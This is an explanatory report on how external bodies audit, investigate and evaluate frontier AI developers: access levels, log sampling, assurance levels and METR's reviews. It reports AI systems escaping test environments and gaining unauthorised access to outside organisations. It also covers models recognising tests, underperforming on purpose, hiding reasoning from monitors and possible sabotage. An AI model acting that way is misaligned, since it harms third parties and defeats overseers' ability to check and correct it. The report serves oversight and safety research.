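# Audit, Investigation and Transparency Reporting by External AI Oversight Bodies

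## External oversight bodies and the powers they can hold

An external oversight body is an organisation outside an AI developer that checks the developer's models or conduct. Regulators, auditing firms, research nonprofits and standing panels of outsiders can all do this work. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws define these companies by computing power, revenue or spending. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead define frontier models by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best. They also observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

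### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Writers on AI oversight use "audit" loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. A narrower usage, close to that of Brundage and colleagues, distinguishes three activities that require different powers.

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do or how it behaves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent one, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with safety questions. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, went into a sealed area of Google's hardware together with AVERI's encrypted questions, so that both stayed confidential during the test. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. An evaluation like this measures the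 model but doesn't show whether the company runs its safety work properly.

An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development (METR, 2026). METR issued the review in two versions, the later one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give, and they count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

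An investigation starts from a suspected breach or a particular incident, and the investigator often has legal power to demand evidence. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, sent both companies requests for information. It had first judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so they are the earliest stage of an investigation.

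### Four kinds of oversight body

Public regulators get their powers from law. The AI Office is the clearest current example for frontier AI, though it is small, with a staff of around 125 according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Regulators who supervise an industry closely usually combine the power to gather information with wide discretion over how to act on it, and that discretion can be dangerous. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, and concludes that frontier AI is such a case.

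Developers hire auditors for a fee, either by choice or because a law requires it. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would require independent audits and continuing assessments, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. The government would license private verification organisations to assess the companies, and could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model and welcomed the bill, considers the power to revoke licences very important.

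Nonprofit evaluators work without statutory authority or fees. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations, the latest of which was done on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 in partnership with the developer. The few listed evaluations without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

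Finally, a company can set up a panel of outsiders and promise to heed it, as Meta did with its Oversight Board for decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Such a panel starts with whatever powers the company grants it.

People disagree about which kind of body should do which job. Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, verification was costly, risk was uncertain and the potential harm to third parties was large. Aviation authorities, for example, help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the safety-critical tests that need access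 to a model's internals, and that private firms under public oversight do most checks of governance and security. The pattern shows what governments have chosen, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes worked best.

Brundage and colleagues lean further towards private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that a state that both regulates and audits AI would concentrate a great deal of power. They still want public authorities to accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. Many of the researchers work at organisations that evaluate or audit AI, where the expertise is, but this also gives them a stake in who does the auditing.

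### From asking to stopping

The powers that an oversight body can hold run roughly from mild to severe.

1. Ask. The developer may refuse. METR depends on this power for its work inside companies.
2. Compel. A law attaches a penalty to silence or to a false answer. Under the AI Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the maker of a general-purpose model risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
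3. Inspect. The body looks for itself, by visiting a site or testing the model. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents fall short. It is also building secure test environments so as not to rely on what providers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
4. Publish. The body puts its findings before the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes that regulators "name and shame" developers who break the rules, much as financial supervisors post the names of insider traders on their websites.
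5. Refer to an authority. A body that cannot punish anyone hands its evidence to one that can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.
6. Order a change. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk. Fathom asked for a fuller set of such tools in the FRONTIER Act, so that the government could press a company to close a gap before catastrophe was imminent.
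7. Stop a model. The Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also impose fines, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives as up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Where the law requires a licence, a regulator can revoke it.

A body can hold a later power without the earlier ones. METR can publish a damning report about a model without being able to make the company answer its questions. A regulator, however, needs the milder powers to use the severe ones, because every enforcement measure depends on adequate information, as *Frontier AI Regulation* points out. An authority that can recall a model but cannot find out what the model does inside the company will rarely have grounds for a recall. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends combining a standing duty on developers to report certain information, investigative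 powers for regulators, and third-party verification of developers' key claims. The duty to report matters because a regulator can hardly demand a document it does not know exists.

### The developer holds the model

The central practical problem of external oversight is that the developer controls the system being overseen. It keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, keeps the logs of what the model did, employs the people who can explain them, and sets the dates of training and release. So the overseer sees what the developer shows it, and the developer's engineers have to carry out any change or shutdown the overseer orders.

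Auditors in every industry face some version of what Stein and colleagues call a "perennial information problem", because they need information that the audited company controls. Frontier AI is a hard case, partly because a company can use a powerful model internally for months while outsiders have nothing to examine. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is also inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), though it adds that outside organisations already have much of the skill they would need.

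Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Evaluators with greater access worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Companies often updated their systems without letting anyone reassess them.

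Terms have improved somewhat since then. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide text, whereas earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But a company could still leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information if it stayed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a company withdrew after seeing what METR planned to write. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

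Legal powers do not remove the problem either. According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, the EU needed months to get a test of Anthropic's Mythos model, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted anonymously that the same thing could happen again. In that case, another government restricted the regulator's access to the model. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Such a duty would have little point if the government could shut the systems down itself.

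Technical arrangements can partly reduce the developer's control. In the AVERI test, both sides had to approve the code before anything ran, so Google could not secretly change the procedure, even though the hardware was Google's. The Commission's planned test environments would go further by moving the testing away from the company. Neither arrangement gives an overseer access to the internal logs or staff, or a say in the release date.

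### Why publication does not settle the question

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why requiring developers to publish more cannot by itself establish that their safety claims are true. First, some of the evidence is legitimately confidential. For example, a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself help that person. Second, much of the rest needs expert interpretation, since a test score means little without the test conditions, which companies often leave out of the documents they release with their models. Third, companies assess their own models under commercial pressure to release them.

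Two historical cases offer some support for the last point. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recall that tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while funding public doubt about it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, yet the company kept calling such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Another consideration limits that support, because a law forcing these firms to publish their internal findings would have done much of the good an auditor could have done.

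The case for disclosure rests partly on cost. Publication is cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use, whereas an audit costs more the more confidence it is meant to give. Disclosure also reaches journalists, academics and campaigners, who are often the first to notice a harm. It is harder to capture, too, because a company cannot buy off every reader of a public document, while a single auditor may depend on the company's fees. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

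The defence holds for many questions. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework (its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks), or whether this year's promises are weaker than last year's. It does not hold for a claim such as "our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests", because readers cannot confirm that the company ran the test as described or that it did not leave out a worse result. The developer may also be honest but wrong. Bommasani and colleagues stress that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology, and a company cannot disclose what it has not found. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing by British and American government institutes identified safety issues before release, and developers then fixed them.

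### "Trust but verify"

The California report tried to combine the two approaches. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, and it was published in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". Because developers know their technology best, the report would have them publish what they know about risks, safety practices and testing. To let outsiders check, it calls for independent evaluations, legal protection for researchers who probe a model in good faith, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and a system for reporting incidents after release. Some information would go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows this design, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, explains that SB 53 relies on companies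 to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while it empowers government bodies to verify the claims. The study adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests that verification is the less developed part of the design. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, also co-led the 2025 report and has since moved to Anthropic.

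## What an auditor needs to see

Early calls for AI audits often didn't specify what the auditor would be allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this question. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access and liken it to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, watch its activations (the internal signals it computes as it works) and retrain it. Grey-box access allows some of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the company built the model and how it uses it, including training data, code and the results of internal tests.

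They argue that one example is enough to prove that a model can fail in some way, but showing that it won't fail requires evidence about all the cases nobody tried. No finite number of prompts can supply that evidence without further assumptions. An auditor with shallow access can therefore show that a model can fail, but needs much more to show that it won't.

### Access to the model

An auditor with black-box access can establish that a model will do some harmful thing, or how it scores on a given test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries are easy to repeat, don't depend on how the model works inside, and produce evidence about the actual system. But auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts and have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that this is an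 unreliable way to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

If a commercial model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. The developer can resolve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switching off the filters that screen prompts and replies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives a better estimate of the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities. To test whether the safeguards work, the auditor also needs the version that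 customers use.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These records often let an auditor tell a refusal from an inability, and may reveal dangerous plans that never reach the final answer. But Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions didn't match their actual reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), describes in an essay summarised by MINT Research how training could make the records even less reliable. A developer sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on nicer-looking examples. Each correction may be reasonable, but after enough of them the records look clean whether or not the behaviour has changed.

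Access to internals lets an auditor run tests that aren't possible through prompting alone. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an auditor who sees these probabilities can estimate, without generating thousands of replies, how often a rare answer would come up. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a forbidden output, so a computer can search for attacks systematically. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor can also retrain the model to test how easily its safety training can be undone. In studies that Casper and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples undid it almost entirely, which matters if someone steals the weights or if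 customers can retrain the model.

Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. An auditor limited to prompts can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but one with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. These methods are imperfect, and nobody has scaled a thorough analysis of this kind to a whole frontier model, so white-box access makes finding a problem more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

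Later research has strengthened the 2024 argument. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities or behaviour that prompting missed. Practice has changed less, though some evaluators now receive reasoning records and more time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They would reserve the deepest level for cases such as a step change in capabilities, and think the shallowest might be enough for a minor update.

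### Access to records and staff

An auditor with full access to a finished model still learns little about how it was developed or what other models the company has. Training data helps explain how it was developed. An auditor who knows how much virology material went into a model, for example, can predict what it may have learned and design tests to match, but can't tell from the data what the model will do with that knowledge.

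Apollo wants auditors to examine intermediate versions of the model as well, since bad behaviour could appear midway through training and then disappear from view before release. It has tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking promises, a late version sided with its grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An auditor with only one of the two versions couldn't have seen the change. The method can therefore detect a shift, but one scenario from an unusual training run can't establish how common such shifts are.

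The developer's own test results help an auditor avoid duplicating tests and look for blind spots, but their usefulness depends heavily on how much detail the developer discloses. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor in METR's position has to trust the company's reading of its own evidence. With full reports and transcripts, the auditor could check whether a low score came from a weak test, or whether the company had reported only results with the safeguards switched on.

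Logs of internal deployment (the company's own use of its models) record what a model did in real work. They matter because internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product, and because a dangerous model may never be released. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of correctly finding the flagship product well controlled but missing a riskier system elsewhere in the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside checks still largely left out internal use. An auditor can use logs to establish that an incident happened and often how, but not to examine activity the company didn't record or to determine what the model would do in a situation that hasn't come up.

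Records of computing use can reveal gaps in the rest of the evidence. If a company's declared training runs account for only 80% of the computing power it used, the auditor can ask about the other 20%. The difference might come from a hidden model or from poor bookkeeping, which would also be worth knowing about. Computing records don't show what a run was for or whether its product is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues add that the accounting is technically hard to do well, so in less intensive audits, auditors will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

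An auditor can check whether anyone acted on a warning by reading governance records, such as release checklists, minutes, risk assessments and the messages in which staff escalated a concern. These records can also confirm that the company completed its required review before a launch. It is harder to tell from them whether the review was serious, since the people who wrote them had their own incentives. In interviews, staff can explain how decisions are made in practice, where corners get cut and which documents matter. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. But people forget things and may hesitate to criticise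 an employer, so interviews work best when the auditor can check the answers against logs and documents.

### A worked example: sampling logs

A large developer's models can generate far more logs than anyone can read, so the auditor has to take a sample. Suppose that a fraction *q* of all logs shows some problem, for example an agent bypassing an access restriction, and that the auditor draws *n* logs at random. Each log has a probability of 1 − *q* of being clean. The probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one problem is

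1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a problem affects one log in a thousand (*q* = 0.1%), an auditor who reads 1,000 random logs has about a 63% chance of catching it, and one who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/*q* logs. A problem in one log per million would therefore require about three million logs, so software would have to do most of the reading.

An auditor who finds nothing in 3,000 random logs can be fairly confident that the problem affects fewer than about one log in a thousand. If the company produces ten million logs a month, there could still be nearly ten thousand bad ones. This confidence also depends on the reviewer recognising the problem on sight. If the problem affects one log in a thousand and the reviewer misses half of the cases, the effective rate drops to 0.05%, and the chance of catching the problem in 3,000 logs is only about 78%.

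None of this works if the developer picks the logs, because the formula applies only when every log, including the bad ones, has the same probability of selection. If the developer chooses, the probability that a bad log turns up can be zero however large *n* is. An auditor therefore learns nothing about the remaining logs from hand-picked clean ones, whether there are 3,000 or 30,000. This can happen even if the developer is honest. An engineer might export logs from the best-documented system, or leave out a project as too sensitive, and so remove the cases that matter.

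Random selection from an incomplete list fails in the same way. So before the auditor draws the random numbers, the developer should commit to a full list of logs in a form that it can't alter unnoticed. The auditor also needs a way to check that the list is complete, such as comparing it with computing records. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling, computing records and protected channels for whistleblowers among their safeguards against selective disclosure, but they ask for these only at the highest levels of assurance.

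### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues based their scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on financial auditing and, for the top level, on arms control treaty verification. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to assume.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Reliance on company statements | Could the audit rule out deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, reasoning records, filters switched off, a few internal documents | Heavy: auditors take statements largely at face value | No |
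| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across departments | Partial: direct evidence comes first, but auditors assume that samples are representative | No, though it could catch negligence and cherry-picked test results |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system, decision or process | Low: auditors directly verify every material part of the safety case | Mostly, but very sophisticated deception could survive |
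| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Minimal: auditors design the checks on the assumption that the company may cheat | Yes, apart from evasion methods that the designers of the checks don't know of |

Brundage and colleagues illustrate the levels with example conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company's own capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could state that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. That statement concerns the whole company, which an AAL-1 auditor has almost no basis to judge.

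They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They think that, with early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they mark both dates as uncertain. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

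An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A company could mislead people by advertising an AAL-1 audit as if it were a safety rating. The claims about AAL-3 and AAL-4 are predictions, since nobody could run such an audit when the paper came out. AVERI, which led the work, also has a mission to promote auditing. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to "envision, enable, and incentivize frontier AI auditing". This is a reason to want evidence from other sources that the upper levels are worth their cost, though not to reject the scale, since the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

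### Security objections and how to answer them

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Someone who stole a model's weights could use it without any of the safeguards on the public product. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out part of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns alone, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Audits also take up security staff's time.

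Companies have sometimes overstated the argument. While lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In response to the security objection, they argue that an auditor can study a model closely without taking a copy away, and that other industries solved similar problems long ago.

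The oldest solution is to bring the auditor to the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a monitored company computer. The auditor could then work flexibly with the weights, and METR has already tried a version of this with access close to an employee's. But the auditor would depend on the developer's premises and equipment. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests, which is difficult to arrange on the company's own machines.

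Remote access can work if the developer limits copying. The auditor sends instructions through an interface, and the developer's servers run them on the model and return only the results. In one version, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model, writes and debugs the tests on it, and then submits them to run on the real one. Developers can add accounts that expire, caps on how much data can be exported, and a record of every file the auditor opens. Withholding the weights is not enough. Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate results would let an outsider reconstruct them, while a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share. They conclude that developers need a way to object to particular requests and have someone else decide. A refusal without adequate justification should count against the developer, and Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse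 inference from it, as financial auditors do.

The developer can limit how many people see the most sensitive material. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the confidential files of both firms and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, a few members of an audit team could review the material under a strict confidentiality agreement and report their conclusions to the rest. Officials of public bodies can hold security clearances, which is partly why Stein and colleagues want these bodies involved in tests of model internals. On the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues observe that developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, so employees may spread more know-how than auditors would. This argument applies better to trade secrets than to model weights, because a single theft of weights could be irreversible.

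Technical methods may eventually reduce how much evaluators and developers need to trust each other. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) stress that remote testing has to protect the evaluator as well as the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that, until recently, either the evaluator had to show the developer the questions or the developer had to hand over the weights. AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite avoided both by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which code is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the test, describes this as probably the first use of an enclave to protect both a frontier-class model and a private test. An earlier trial by Anthropic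 and the British government's AI institute used public stand-ins, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The code was the difficult part because Google's software for running the model also contains trade secrets. The design lets Google black out sections of the code if those sections can call only approved functions without network access. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing it couldn't send the questions out. MINT Research reports that the pilot fell short of this design. AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement about which code was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google on that point.

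Computing overhead is no longer much of an obstacle. The pilot's technical report puts it below 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that, with the right software and settings, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones on newer chips. The pilot mainly required people's time, for legal agreements and code review. It ran a question-and-answer test on a small model that fitted on one chip, so it showed only how to make black-box testing confidential. A similar enclave could run an auditor's analysis of a model's internals, but the pilot did not demonstrate this. An enclave also does not give an auditor access to a company's minutes or staff.

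### Why findings expire

An auditor examines a particular model in a particular set-up during a particular period. Developers then change the system, and adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some customers to a different model can alter the risk even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because developers release new versions and people invent new ways to attack the old ones. The new attacks can make a finding outdated even when the developer changes nothing. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about governance last longest, since companies seldom change who may approve or block a release. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly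 110 days, so an annual audit of a model would usually describe a superseded one, while an annual audit of the company's decision procedures might still be accurate.

Evaluators may also have too little time before a release. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got only about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but usually not enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. If the period is longer, however, the developer may keep working on the model and release something different from what the evaluator saw.

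Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the finding lapse when any of them changes. Auditors can confirm that the model in use is the one they tested by comparing statistical "signatures" of the two. Slow-changing matters would get a thorough review once or twice a year, with a new review after major releases and incidents, and software would monitor the rest continuously. Deciding which changes count is still an unsolved problem. Accountants have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for a change in what a model can do.

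### Models that recognise a test

It has become doubtful whether models behave in tests as they would in use, although auditors usually assume they do. When Apollo Research ran one of its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model almost always recognised it as a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations in a broader study by Apollo and the research training programme MATS, which covered 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly to conceal an ability.

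The clues can be small. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied tests in which the evaluator plants words in the model's own earlier replies. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 spotted planted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, varied who the user appeared to be. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, reported less confidence about their own behaviour and reasoned more often when they took the user for a known AI researcher or someone at certain AI organisations. They could also be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, and varied between models and individuals. But some programming assistants put the user's email address into the model's input, so an auditor who logs in with a work address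 may change the result.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in one case out of a thousand when it doesn't suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises 90% of tests. The misbehaviour rate that the auditor can observe falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and by the sampling formula, the chance of catching the problem in 3,000 tests falls from 95% to about 26%. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. An auditor would rarely know the true recognition rate. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce and worked on the user study, told Krywko that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

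Chiodo's answer is to sample what the model does when nobody appears to be watching, which is another argument for access to deployment logs. Steinhardt objects that random sampling of real use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Logs show an auditor how a model behaves in ordinary work, but only after the fact, so the auditor also needs tests to find dangers that haven't yet arisen. Access to internals may make those tests more reliable, since an auditor can retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities or check its activations for signs of deliberate underperformance. Brundage and colleagues expect such checks from AAL-2 upwards. At AAL-1, an auditor who sees good behaviour in a test often can't tell whether the model would behave the same way outside it.

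## What outside reviewers of AI companies have been allowed to do

Until 2025, outside review of a frontier model usually meant testing it. OpenAI had given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI says the groups testing GPT-5 used their own methods to study areas including long autonomous work, deception and cyberattack skills. The arrangements were loose. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats METR's description of its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". METR had no formal commitments of access at the time.

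Over the next year or so, reviewers gained much more access, first reading unredacted documents and eventually working from desks inside the companies. They got almost all of this access by agreement with the company under review, so the terms vary a lot between engagements.

A review that METR described in October 2025 shows how narrow the terms could be. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and had run experiments to test whether a malicious person could retrain it past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments' method. OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope, so METR could suggest improvements to the experiments but had little room to investigate a different question. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's public post. METR made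 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group.

### Checking a company's own argument

Five days later METR published a review for which it had much better access. Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on Anthropic's planned redactions.

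METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's access in detail. From 20 August, a small METR team had the unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and a shared chat channel with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also gave METR a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from its alignment tests, and let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

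METR couldn't observe some of the facts it needed, so it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and that the company hadn't trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated GPT-5. Because the checklist recorded only the company's own claims, METR took two precautions against false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could notice errors, and it asked to interview employees who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact staff privately. METR had completed only one interview before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, though one interview is weak evidence about a whole company.

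METR's questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning misleading as a record. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR depended on Anthropic to investigate itself honestly to get this answer. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

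METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a misaligned aim "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read. The model might also recognise tests without writing this down, which would weaken the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. A current model might be able to do either if the company took no precautions.

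Anthropic asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, the public reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and society's, and whether any redacted passage bore on METR's disagreements. The redacted passages concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and the progress of some internal research. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marks each one where it occurs, so readers know that the rest of the text is intact. It asked for one change, a summary of the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but withheld the estimate itself. METR considered this appropriate and said these were the only redactions material to its own assessment.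 The public therefore knows that METR reviewed this evidence, but cannot check it.

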